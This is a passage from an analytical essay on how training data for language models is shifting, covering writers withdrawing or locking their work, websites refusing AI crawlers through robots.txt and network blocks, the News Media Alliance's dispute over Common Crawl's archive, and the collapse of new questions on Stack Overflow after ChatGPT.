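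Some writers objected to their work losing its context. One essayist, who had published throughout a gender transition, was comfortable with people reading the work online, where they could see when each piece was written, but feared that a model trained on it could be used against transgender people. A Black writer worried that models blend many sources into art without any racial identity, which would mostly benefit white people in power. If writers like these withdraw, training data will lose personal accounts that few others could supply.

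But two writers from racial groups that are under-represented in literature and in model output were enthusiastic about contributing, and one of them wanted "more diversity in some of these models". Belonging to a minority therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a writer will withdraw. Whether a corpus includes a writer's account of racism could depend on whether the writer distrusts AI companies or wants models to be trained on it.

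Most of this evidence concerns attitudes, which the writers had few ways to act on. One novelist found her work in Books3, a dataset of pirated books, and emailed her agent, who had received the same complaint dozens of times that week and could offer no remedy. Staying offline would not have kept her novels out of Books3, and she could not stop publishing without losing her living. Writers can therefore strongly oppose AI training while writing almost as much as before.

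The one clear change in behaviour in the interviews followed from winning awards, not from AI training. A science fiction writer who used to share many ideas on social media became more hesitant after the awards because the ideas now seemed more valuable. To an outside observer, this would look like withdrawal from AI training. A poet came closer to withdrawing work because of AI, saying that if anyone asked for consent, the poet would hold back some pieces until they had "gotten the value out of them". Such a delay would make a corpus out of date on some subjects but would not permanently remove the work.

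### Locking, deleting and complaining

Fan fiction authors can withdraw their stories from the open web without giving up publication. Archive of Our Own, a large nonprofit fan fiction archive, lets them restrict a story to readers with an account, which keeps it out of Common Crawl's later crawls. Authors who lock a story lose passing readers and visitors from search engines, but they lose much less than if they stopped publishing, so locking could be more common.

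Locking stories could also remove the most candid work from public view first. One fan fiction writer told Gero and colleagues that some writing is "deeply personal" and that putting it into a model showed a disturbing lack of care. Such a writer might leave a comic adventure open but lock a story based on her own illness. A researcher with an account could test this by comparing the subjects of locked and open stories by the same authors, before and after a well-publicised case of scraping. Without that comparison, a large number of locked stories would prove little, because authors also lock their work to avoid harassment or hide it from relatives and employers.

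Deleting old work attracts more attention than withholding new work but may achieve less. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a partnership with OpenAI. Some users deleted or defaced their answers in protest, and moderators restored posts and suspended accounts. Deleting an answer removes it only from future copies of the site, since earlier crawls and datasets may already contain it. More would be lost if the protesters stopped answering new questions. To measure that loss, researchers would have to separate the protesters from the many people who stopped visiting the site because chatbots could answer their questions.

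Complaints about training are widespread. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 about harm from AI. About 74,000 of these concerned privacy, and training without consent was one of the four kinds of privacy complaint. Users wrote of "horror" at discovering that companies trained on their data. Many found it hard to opt out, sometimes because an update had reset their choice, and some looked for "anti-AI filters" to protect their files.

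These numbers don't measure what share of people object. The team chose the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest proportions of posts about AI harm and excluded comments. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. When two researchers checked a sample, they agreed with the model on about 70% of the posts it had flagged. Studies of complaints on a public site also tend to miss the people who reacted most strongly. This collection reflects users' deletions, so someone who wiped an account in protest could be missing from it, while someone who complained and kept posting would remain.

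### Competition is a different reason to stop

Artists may stop posting because a machine can now produce similar pictures in seconds, whether or not it was trained on their work. This competition can reduce public work even if every artist in the training data consented. Lin studied DeviantArt, an online art community, and Huang and colleagues studied Lofter, a Chinese platform popular with fan artists. Both sites introduced image generators. Such a tool can fill a site with competing pictures, and artists may also suspect that the company trained it on their work. A fall in uploads after the launch does not show whether competition or suspicion about training mattered more.

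The Unsplash experiment separates the two better. The dataset appeared about two years before image generators became widely available, so competition from them can't easily explain the early decline. After August 2022 both groups of photographers faced the same generators, so much of the effect of competition should cancel out when the groups are compared. Some may remain, because professionals and landscape photographers may have had more to lose than others.

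The same distinction appears in the interviews. One fantasy novelist would have considered giving consent if nobody could use the model to compete with her, but she thought this was impossible to guarantee. A romance novelist, expecting that many more people would soon be able to do the same job, had asked a financial adviser how soon retirement was possible. Another expected loyal readers to keep buying books for their particular style. One interviewee recalled that the magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped taking submissions when it was flooded with machine-generated stories. New writers, including those who had never objected to AI training, lost a place to publish.

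Competition from AI and objections to AI training probably remove different text. Competition should most discourage work that a model can easily imitate, such as routine product descriptions, and a corpus can lose a lot of that without losing many distinct views. Objections depend on what writers believe about AI companies, so they can remove original work that no model could replace. The remedies also differ. Payment or a reliable opt-out might bring back a novelist who objects to training, but an opt-out wouldn't help one whose readers have switched to AI books.

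Competition from AI might improve what people write. In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans models users who contribute to a shared resource, such as a question-and-answer site, where each is tempted to leave the work to others. When an AI trained on their contributions can produce similar ones, users in the model have more reason to make contributions that take greater effort, and overall quality rises. On a programming site, for example, AI might answer the routine questions and leave people to explain the unusual ones. The result is theoretical and applies to people who want to improve a public good. Photographers who object to a company's use of their work may not share that motive. A site can also gain in quality while losing some of its range of opinion.

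### Writing so that models will learn

Some people want models to learn from their work. In *You Should Write More Online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people who stop writing erase their facts, values and preferences from future models. Gwern would pay to have all of Gwern.net in training corpora, and publishes code with detailed explanations so that models get better at the tasks Gwern cares about. Gwern accepts that there are dangers, including that models can identify anonymous authors from their style, but argues that the dangers are immediate while the benefits come later, so short-sighted or cautious people are withdrawing at the wrong time.

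Part of the argument for writing early is that developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models produced, as Olmo 3's team did for mathematics and code. If a value or a way of reasoning enters early, later models may inherit it through that text, and the original author's influence could grow. How reliably unusual views survive this process is a separate question, but an important one for anyone who writes for this reason.

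The writer Gwern's experience makes it plausible that one person can influence language models. Models can imitate Gwern's style, and a mentor character called "Gwern" apparently appears in some of their conversations, particularly when they discuss being language models. Another writer, Janus, traces the character to Gwern's early essays about GPT-3. But Gwern's experience is weak evidence of what most people could achieve, because few others were writing seriously about that subject at the time, and Gwern has published a great deal under one stable name.

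One writer's work is usually a tiny share of a model's training data. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 45 million of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Many of the writers Gero and colleagues interviewed found it hard to see how their work could matter at that scale, and one described their contribution as "a little drop of water in a huge ocean". The case for writing is much stronger on subjects that few others cover, such as conditions at one hospital.

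The people most likely to follow this advice already know how training works, have time to write, and face little danger if someone identifies them. Software developers and AI enthusiasts fit that description better than the nurse does. A small group could have a large effect on subjects that few others discuss. If 1% of the people with an opinion on some question each write ten times as much as each of the others, they produce about 9% of the text. Clear explanations may also be unusually likely to pass quality filters like the Olmo team's.

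Writing for models could also make them more representative. The two enthusiastic writers from under-represented groups wanted models to reflect people like them, and a poet in the same study liked the idea of contributing "to the future". One professional novelist, who had never used a language model, thought that influencing how such a machine thinks might be a better claim to a place in history than an encyclopedia entry. The interviews show that some people outside the technology industry want to influence models, but not that anyone had yet written more for that reason. The evidence for deliberate contribution is therefore weaker than the evidence for withdrawal on Unsplash.

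Asking everyone for consent would not remove the problem. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In?* that people who agree to AI training may differ systematically from those who refuse, and that telling people about the training may itself change their behavior. A corpus from only willing contributors would respect objectors' wishes, but it would overrepresent people who trust AI companies or want to influence their models. Some contributors would also write differently because they knew a model would learn from their work. For example, a blogger might explain her values more carefully than she would to friends and leave out doubts she would normally admit.

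## Which websites refuse AI crawlers, and what remains

A website's owner decides whether AI crawlers may collect everyone's work on the site, while individual writers who object to AI training decide only about their own. If the owner of the nursing forum refuses OpenAI's crawler, the crawler loses access to thousands of nurses' posts, including those by nurses who would have been glad for a model to learn from them. This lowers a, the chance that text is open to crawlers, in the formula from the first section. Such refusals skew a corpus only if they are more common among sites that carry some views than among sites that carry others.

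### How a site refuses

Most refusals consist of two lines in robots.txt:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A rule that names only OpenAI's training crawler doesn't cover others, so a site that also wants to refuse Anthropic and Common Crawl has to add ClaudeBot and CCBot. Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, found "a lot of typos" in the files where publishers list crawlers, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*.

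Many robots.txt files name Google-Extended, which lets a site ask Google to keep its pages out of the Gemini chatbot. It isn't a separate crawler, because Google collects pages for search and AI with the same one. The request doesn't cover AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. To stay out of those, a site would also have to refuse Google's search crawler.

Network-level blocking works even on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, provided the server recognises them. The site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, returns an error when an AI crawler requests a page. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites while posing as two of Anthropic's crawlers, and 14% of the sites blocked them. Only 2% of those sites also refused the two crawlers by name in robots.txt. Most research on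 opt-outs is based on robots.txt files, so it misses many of these blocks.

A paywall keeps out both crawlers and people who haven't paid. A licence gives a particular developer permission to use text that other developers may not use.

### Which crawlers comply

Liu and colleagues also built two small websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers, and recorded every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed the files, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but did not obey it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT about them, visited once without reading the file, although it obeyed in a separate test.

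Smaller operators were much less likely to obey robots.txt. The team tested 23 outside crawlers that apps in ChatGPT's store use to fetch pages. Twenty never requested the file, and only one read and obeyed it. The researchers identified crawlers by their declared names and internet addresses, so they could have missed a company that disguised its crawler as an ordinary browser.

A refusal in robots.txt therefore probably keeps new pages out of the largest AI companies' own training crawls, but these companies can still get the same text in other ways. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, point out that a site may refuse GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. A page that ChatGPT-User fetches can then become part of a conversation that OpenAI trains on. Other companies may also sell copies. According to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave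 Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, the *New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave Software, which makes a web browser, of selling scraped articles to leading AI developers. No court has yet ruled on the accusation.

### How many sites refuse

Refusals were rare until OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined old copies of the robots.txt files from sites in three training corpora derived from Common Crawl. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these corpora came from sites that completely refused at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 that share was between 5% and 7%. Among the roughly 4,000 largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

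No single developer faced losses that large. In the largest sources of the C4 corpus, sites that refused OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, those that refused Common Crawl supplied 13.3%, and those that refused Meta supplied 4.1%. These figures describe what a new crawl would have to leave out, since the text was already in the corpora. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4's tokens, but most crawlers ignore them.

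More recent counts vary widely with the choice of sites. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites, and 10.6% of the sites completely refused GPTBot. The rate was 25.2% among the top thousand. Shopping sites refused less often (4.0%) than news and entertainment sites (over 14%).

Ordinary websites refuse AI crawlers even less often. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined more than 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share with an opt-out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These are probably underestimates, because Lawenda's lists of sites came from Common Crawl and so left out many that refuse its crawler.

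Large news organisations are at the other extreme. Tobitt reports that in January 2026, 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites refused at least one training crawler. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a wider survey of about 500 publishers by the news industry's technical standards body, found that half refused none of the AI crawlers on its list, while 41.3% refused CCBot and 38.1% refused GPTBot.

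Almost every website still admits AI crawlers, but many of the largest professional publishers refuse them. A training corpus can therefore lose much of its recent journalism.

### Reputable outlets refuse more often

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 news outlets to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation whose reviewers grade outlets for accuracy and political leaning. Overall, 34.2% of the outlets refused GPTBot, but the rate differed widely between groups.

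| Rating of the outlet | Share that refuse GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The political gap may partly be a gap in quality. If neutral outlets also tend to have high accuracy ratings, the two halves of the table may describe much the same difference. Some well-known conservative newspapers also refuse crawlers. In January 2026 the *Daily Mail*, the *Telegraph* and the *New York Post* refused every AI crawler that Tobitt's article covered, while the *Independent*, Politico and Fox News admitted them all.

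The difference between left and right also nearly disappears under another measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined about 15,000 websites that an earlier study had scored by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites that both parties shared, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared mostly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mostly by Republicans. On this evidence, opt-outs disproportionately remove text from the political middle, and the claim that they favour the right depends on whose ratings one uses.

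Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that publish misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. Popularity did not fully explain this gap. The reputable share had been 23% in September 2023. The result supports Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's but isn't independent of it, because both teams relied on Media Bias/Fact Check. That source mainly covers English-language outlets.

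The gap between reputable and misinformation sites narrows when network-level blocking is included. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages while posing as ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites turned them away. About 42% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot in robots.txt. Even if no misinformation site used both methods, only about 29% of them would shut ClaudeBot out, compared with at least 42% of reputable sites. This comparison is rough because the percentages come from slightly different sets of sites. Reputable sites are still harder to reach, but by much less than the figures of 60.0% and 9.1% suggest.

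Money probably explains much of the difference. A newspaper sells the articles it pays reporters to write, and may lose readers to a chatbot that summarises them. A site run mainly to persuade people gains from having its text in as many models as possible. Liu and colleagues found some popular right-wing misinformation sites among the small number that explicitly invite AI crawlers, and suggest that the sites' operators may hope to spread their claims through models.

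### Whether opt-outs have already changed training data

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the effect by comparing a 2020 release of FineWeb, a cleaned English-language dataset made from Common Crawl, with one from 2025. Text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% of tokens to 0.26%. Hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and hyperpartisan left-wing content from 18.9% to 22.4%. They also report that hyperpartisan sites as a whole rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

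These percentages can't all have the same denominator. The two wings add up to 38.2% in 2020 and 47.2% in 2025, far more than the combined figures. A fifth of all English web text is also unlikely to come from hyperpartisan right-wing sites, so the larger percentages are probably shares of text from politically rated sites only. The paper does not state the denominator for any of them. Its discussion gives much bigger increases from before 2023 to after, 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right. All of these figures show change in the same direction, but they do not give a reliable estimate of its size.

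A comparison of 2020 with 2025 also doesn't show that opt-outs caused the combined increase. More than half of that period had passed before sites began refusing AI crawlers in large numbers. Some newspapers closed or put up paywalls in those years, partisan sites may have published more, and Common Crawl may have chosen different pages. Most of the headline figures are for refusals of GPTBot, which have no direct effect on FineWeb because Common Crawl collects its pages with CCBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report the increase "without inferring causation".

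Opt-outs are common enough to produce a change of about this size, though that doesn't rule out the other explanations. Suppose hyperpartisan sites supplied 27.7% of the text from politically rated sites in 2020, and every site supplied an equal amount. If 7% of those sites and 18.5% of the balanced ones then withdrew, the hyperpartisan share would rise to 30.4%, close to the reported 31.0%. This calculation uses refusal rates for GPTBot, but the study found similar results for CCBot.

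A better test would apply the Unsplash study's method to newspapers. Researchers could compare how much text FineWeb contains from newspapers that refused CCBot and from similar newspapers that did not, before and after each refusal.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found strong evidence against a general decline in educational quality. They scored samples from every FineWeb release since 2015 with a program that rates how educational a text is. The share of tokens that passed the threshold rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, the dataset's educational subset, came from pages whose sites now refuse access to Common Crawl, so other educational text must have made up for any loss. The program scores text on its usefulness for teaching, though, so a good explanation of photosynthesis can replace a newspaper investigation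 without lowering the score. We can therefore learn little from these scores about the range of political views or the supply of original reporting.

### Whose decision an opt-out records

An opt-out may be a default set by a platform or hosting company rather than a choice by whoever wrote the page. Lawenda compared sites' robots.txt files with the templates that web companies supply to their customers. Defaults accounted for 78% of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries. The Slovak share was 30% in a random sample of all the country's registered domains, which avoids the gaps in Common Crawl's lists.

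Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from one company, Shoptet, which hosts online shops. In August or September 2026 it apparently began adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that permits search but refuses AI training. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60% of Shoptet's Czech shops have the line. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

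Website owners seldom refuse AI crawlers when they have to switch the refusal on. Squarespace, a website builder, offers an opt-out that is off by default, and only 0.19% of its sites in Lawenda's data use it. At IdoSell, a Polish shop platform where the refusal is on by default, 95.2% of shops have it. Owners' views on AI training are unlikely to differ enough between the two platforms to explain this gap.

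The lack of an opt-out is equally poor evidence of consent. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Three-quarters of those artists said they would probably use it after reading a short explanation. But most of the popular hosting services the team examined don't let artists edit the file. Squarespace has a setting to refuse AI crawlers, but only 17% of 293 professional artists with Squarespace sites had turned it on.

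The owner of a site with many writers can refuse crawlers access to pages that other people wrote. Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias that fans write about films and games, asked Common Crawl in 2026 to exclude its whole site. The volunteers who wrote those pages may have agreed, objected or never heard about it. A newspaper's refusal also covers the readers' letters it prints.

Opt-out counts are therefore a much better measure of how much text is restricted than of what authors want. The distinction also matters in EU law, which lets developers mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved the right to refuse. The AI Act requires developers to respect such reservations. Lawenda notes that it is still legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision.

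Shoptet's default probably has little effect on the balance of opinion in training data, because shops mostly publish product descriptions. Common Crawl also still collects many of these shops' pages, because the line refuses a particular use of the pages without blocking the crawler. It therefore keeps text out of training only if developers check for it. But if a company that hosted personal blogs refused all crawlers by default, new crawls could lose the work of thousands of writers who never made that choice.

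### The dispute over Common Crawl's archive

A new line in robots.txt does not affect pages that a crawler has already copied. This is the main issue in a dispute between news publishers and Common Crawl, whose archive still holds articles copied before the publishers began to refuse crawlers.

The News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), dated April 29, acknowledges that Common Crawl has committed to obeying robots.txt, but complains that Common Crawl has not removed old articles, which some alliance members had asked it to do more than two and a half years earlier. The alliance wants Common Crawl to delete articles when publishers ask and to prohibit the use of its archive for AI. It also asked the nonprofit to "close the backdoor" in a separate statement, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*. CNN, NBC and USA Today are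 among the 20 publishers that joined the effort, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the trade body's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl had misled publishers about removals. Common Crawl had agreed to remove *New York Times* articles, but *The Atlantic* found in November 2025 that they were still available. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, denied lying to publishers and said the nonprofit had always been open about how complex and slow removal was. He also denied that its crawler goes behind paywalls.

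Common Crawl presents itself as a public resource for research, but the News Media Alliance replies that AI companies benefit from the archive and help pay for it. By the alliance's count, donors with close links to AI companies or data brokers gave more than 60% of the donations Common Crawl received in 2024.

Today's opt-outs leave old crawls intact, so a developer who respects every refusal can still train a model on a newspaper's articles from 2015. If Common Crawl deleted those articles, anyone building a new corpus from its archive would lose the older reporting too, although copies in existing datasets such as C4 would survive. Many of the sites in the alliance's letter belong to small-town newspapers, which may hold the only detailed public record of a local hospital or council. A few large companies own most of those papers, so a single decision can remove the reporting on dozens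 of towns.

Some publishers now block libraries as well as AI crawlers. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, describes how major outlets stopped the Wayback Machine from saving their pages because they feared that AI companies would train on the copies. These blocks could also make opt-outs harder to study, because Longpre and colleagues and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues both relied on the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files.

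### Licences and the cost of refusing

Developers can get some of the text that publishers withhold, but only by paying for a licence. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had announced deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and the owner of Stack Overflow. Other sites removed their restrictions without any announced deal.

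Licences can make one developer's corpus different from another's. Investopedia, *People* magazine and the recipe site Allrecipes admitted GPTBot after their owner signed with OpenAI in 2024. In April 2026 the same three sites were on the News Media Alliance's list of sites that wanted Common Crawl to exclude them. OpenAI can therefore use their text, while researchers who build open models from Common Crawl may not get new pages. The value of a in the formula is therefore different for each developer.

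Licensing replaces only part of what opt-outs remove. A large publisher can negotiate, but a local paper or a nursing forum may have nobody to do it and too little text to interest a buyer. Developers also choose what to buy based on what they find useful. Publishers that can't agree on terms may sue instead. In *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, Tobitt (2026) listed a suit by Canadian publishers against Anthropic among the newest cases in November.

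Publishers that refuse AI crawlers may also lose readers. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) compared newspapers that refused the crawlers with others that had not yet done so or never did. Weekly visits to large publishers fell by about 7% in the six weeks after they refused. Some of the lost visits might have been the crawlers' own, so Zhao and Berman also used a panel that records only people's browsing. It showed a drop of about the same size, though the estimate was less precise. Results for smaller publishers were also uncertain. Zhao and Berman think the most likely reason for the drop is that chatbots mentioned these newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them.

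Publishers chose when to block crawlers, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. A newspaper that expected to lose readers may have been quicker to block them. The main analysis also stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews and search engines began sending publishers fewer visitors. Blocking might now lose a newspaper fewer visitors if chatbots send few readers anyway, or more if people increasingly find their news through chatbots. If the loss is large, newspapers that depend on visitors may reopen their sites to crawlers, while those that rely on subscriptions can keep blocking them.

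## Questions that move from public forums to private chatbots

When people take a question to a chatbot instead of a forum, they leave no public text to collect, whereas crawler blocks and licences determine who may collect text that is already public. Most people choose the chatbot for convenience, not out of fear.

### What disappears with one question

Suppose a programmer's code stops working after an update. A few years ago she might have posted the error message on Stack Overflow, where a stranger would have suggested a fix and someone else might have added that it no longer worked in version 3. Other programmers would have found the thread through a search engine. Now she pastes the error into a chatbot, and the answer stays in her chat history, where no other programmer can see any mistakes in it. As KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) points out, colleagues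 with the same problem ask again and get slightly different answers.

The site may also lose a future contributor. For *Good Question!* (2026), Wachs, Röseler and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022, and followed 22,856 askers. Within four weeks, 18.4% of those who received an upvote had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others. Those who received an upvote were also 6.3% more likely to ask another question. This was partly because upvotes made questions more visible and so attracted answers, and people who had received help seemed more willing to give it. The effect on answering lasted at least twelve weeks, and first-time posters responded much like everyone else.

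A programmer who asks a chatbot never gets that encouragement. The experiment shows one way that people who ask questions start answering them, but it ended before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how many contributors the site has lost to chatbots.

This shift matters for AI training because developers have relied heavily on question-and-answer sites. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, contributed about 3.4 times as much text by weight as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used training corpus, according to Wachs and colleagues.

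### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. They expected a smaller effect on Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, and the Russian version of Stack Overflow because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in China or Russia. They expected the same for Mathematics and Math Overflow because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The study used difference-in-differences, like the Unsplash study.

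Posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of about 15% relative to the comparison sites over the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and the gap had reached about 25% by the end of that period. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites also used ChatGPT.

The estimate could also be too high, since it includes the effects of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow in those months. For example, the site banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT appeared, which may have removed some answers from the count. But the earlier decline was too slow to explain the result. Weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, and then fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in six months.

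Stack Overflow has since lost nearly all its new questions. *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reported 1,304 new questions in July 2026, down from about 207,000 in March 2014. Both numbers come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database. Other counts for the same July differ. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) used an early August result from the same tool. The blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* gives 1,346, and KIberblick found 1,175 in data from October 24.

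Deletions probably explain most of these differences, because the tool leaves out questions that users or moderators have since deleted. But they can't explain why KIberblick's later data has more questions for June 2026 than PPC Land's (1,705 against 1,076). The count for any single month is uncertain, though every version is about 99% below the peak. KIberblick's figures for August and September are 1,019 and 969. The site received 808 questions in the first 24 days of October, a rate of just over 1,000 a month.

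PPC Land's yearly totals from the same database show how much of the decline came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

| Year | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

Questions on Stack Overflow fell by 39% in the six years to 2022, and then by 92% in three years. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. Many users blame the site's treatment of beginners. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met obstacles such as being closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2023 strike by moderators and contributors. The immediate dispute was over AI-generated content, but the paper's title suggests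 older trouble between the company and its volunteers. Many people already disliked asking questions on the site, which may partly explain why they left so quickly for chatbots.

Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community replied on October 29, 2026 that people predicting the site's death confuse "a change in how people access knowledge" with the loss of that knowledge (quoted in Slashdot, *Stack Overflow*, 2026). In the company's latest survey, which received 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow, 2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking harder questions and using the site to check AI answers. An earlier retrospective, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), shows that AI use among surveyed developers rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

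Stack Overflow's archive of about 24 million questions is still useful to people and models, as the company says, but a developer who checks a chatbot's answer against a thread from 2019 adds nothing to it. The company has also begun testing a service where AI agents share solutions with each other. This could produce new technical text, but it would not replace what human programmers used to write.

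### Why Reddit looks different

People may still ask each other for help on other sites, even though questions on Stack Overflow have fallen. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical information, including r/legaladvice, r/techsupport and r/learnpython, with 90 hobby communities. A chatbot is less likely to replace a hobby community such as r/knitting, where members mostly share projects and photographs.

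The study compared posts in informational and hobby communities on Reddit from December 2021 to May 2022 with posts from the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release. Comparing the same months controls for seasonal swings, and the hobby communities control for changes that affected all of Reddit. Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The rise was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval excludes a relative fall larger than 3.4%.

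Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the calculation at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. The average for informational communities was close to zero, as expected. In communities for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year, so ignoring the earlier trend would have meant attributing the whole drop to ChatGPT.

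The evidence about human-written posts is weaker because the totals may include AI-written posts. Ibrahim and Zaki ran an AI-text detector on 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They calibrated it with text from four language models, since some models are harder to detect than others. Depending on the model used for calibration, the AI-written share rose by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities. A difference of about 5.1 points could hide an 8.3% fall in human posts, the fall that Gao and Hahn reported for Reddit advice communities. All four estimates are below 5.1, but for three of the four models the confidence interval extends above it.

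The study can therefore rule out an 8.3% fall in all posts, but not in human-written ones. The two results also cover different periods: the main count ends in May 2023, while the detector results include text from as late as November 2025. In that later period, posts in informational communities were up 24% from before ChatGPT, relative to hobby communities. This rise is hard to interpret because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and introduced AI Overviews in 2024, which may have changed how many people came to Reddit. Even so, a large hidden fall in human posts seems unlikely.

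Burtch, Lee and Chen found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers, so subject alone does not explain the difference between Reddit and Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's stricter rules may push people with borderline questions towards a chatbot. Techzine reports another explanation from someone in the software industry, that engineers go to Reddit to discuss subjects they care about with other people. On Stack Overflow they mainly want a working answer, and a chatbot's may do just as well. If so, Stack Overflow is a poor guide to what will happen on forums where people want to hear about each other's experience, such as the nursing forum mentioned earlier.

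### Who leaves, and which questions go first

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow fell by similar amounts among first-time posters and people with more than 100 earlier posts. The votes that posts received barely changed, so the missing posts were probably not much worse than the ones that remained.

Later reports suggest that experts are now leaving faster. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) describes AI as driving experts away from Stack Overflow. Huxiu reports that contributors with high reputations are leaving at an increasing rate because AI-generated content makes it harder for others to recognise the effort behind expert answers. If so, experts are leaving for a different reason than people with questions, who turn to chatbots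 for convenience. But experts may also be writing less because there are fewer questions to answer, and counting their posts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

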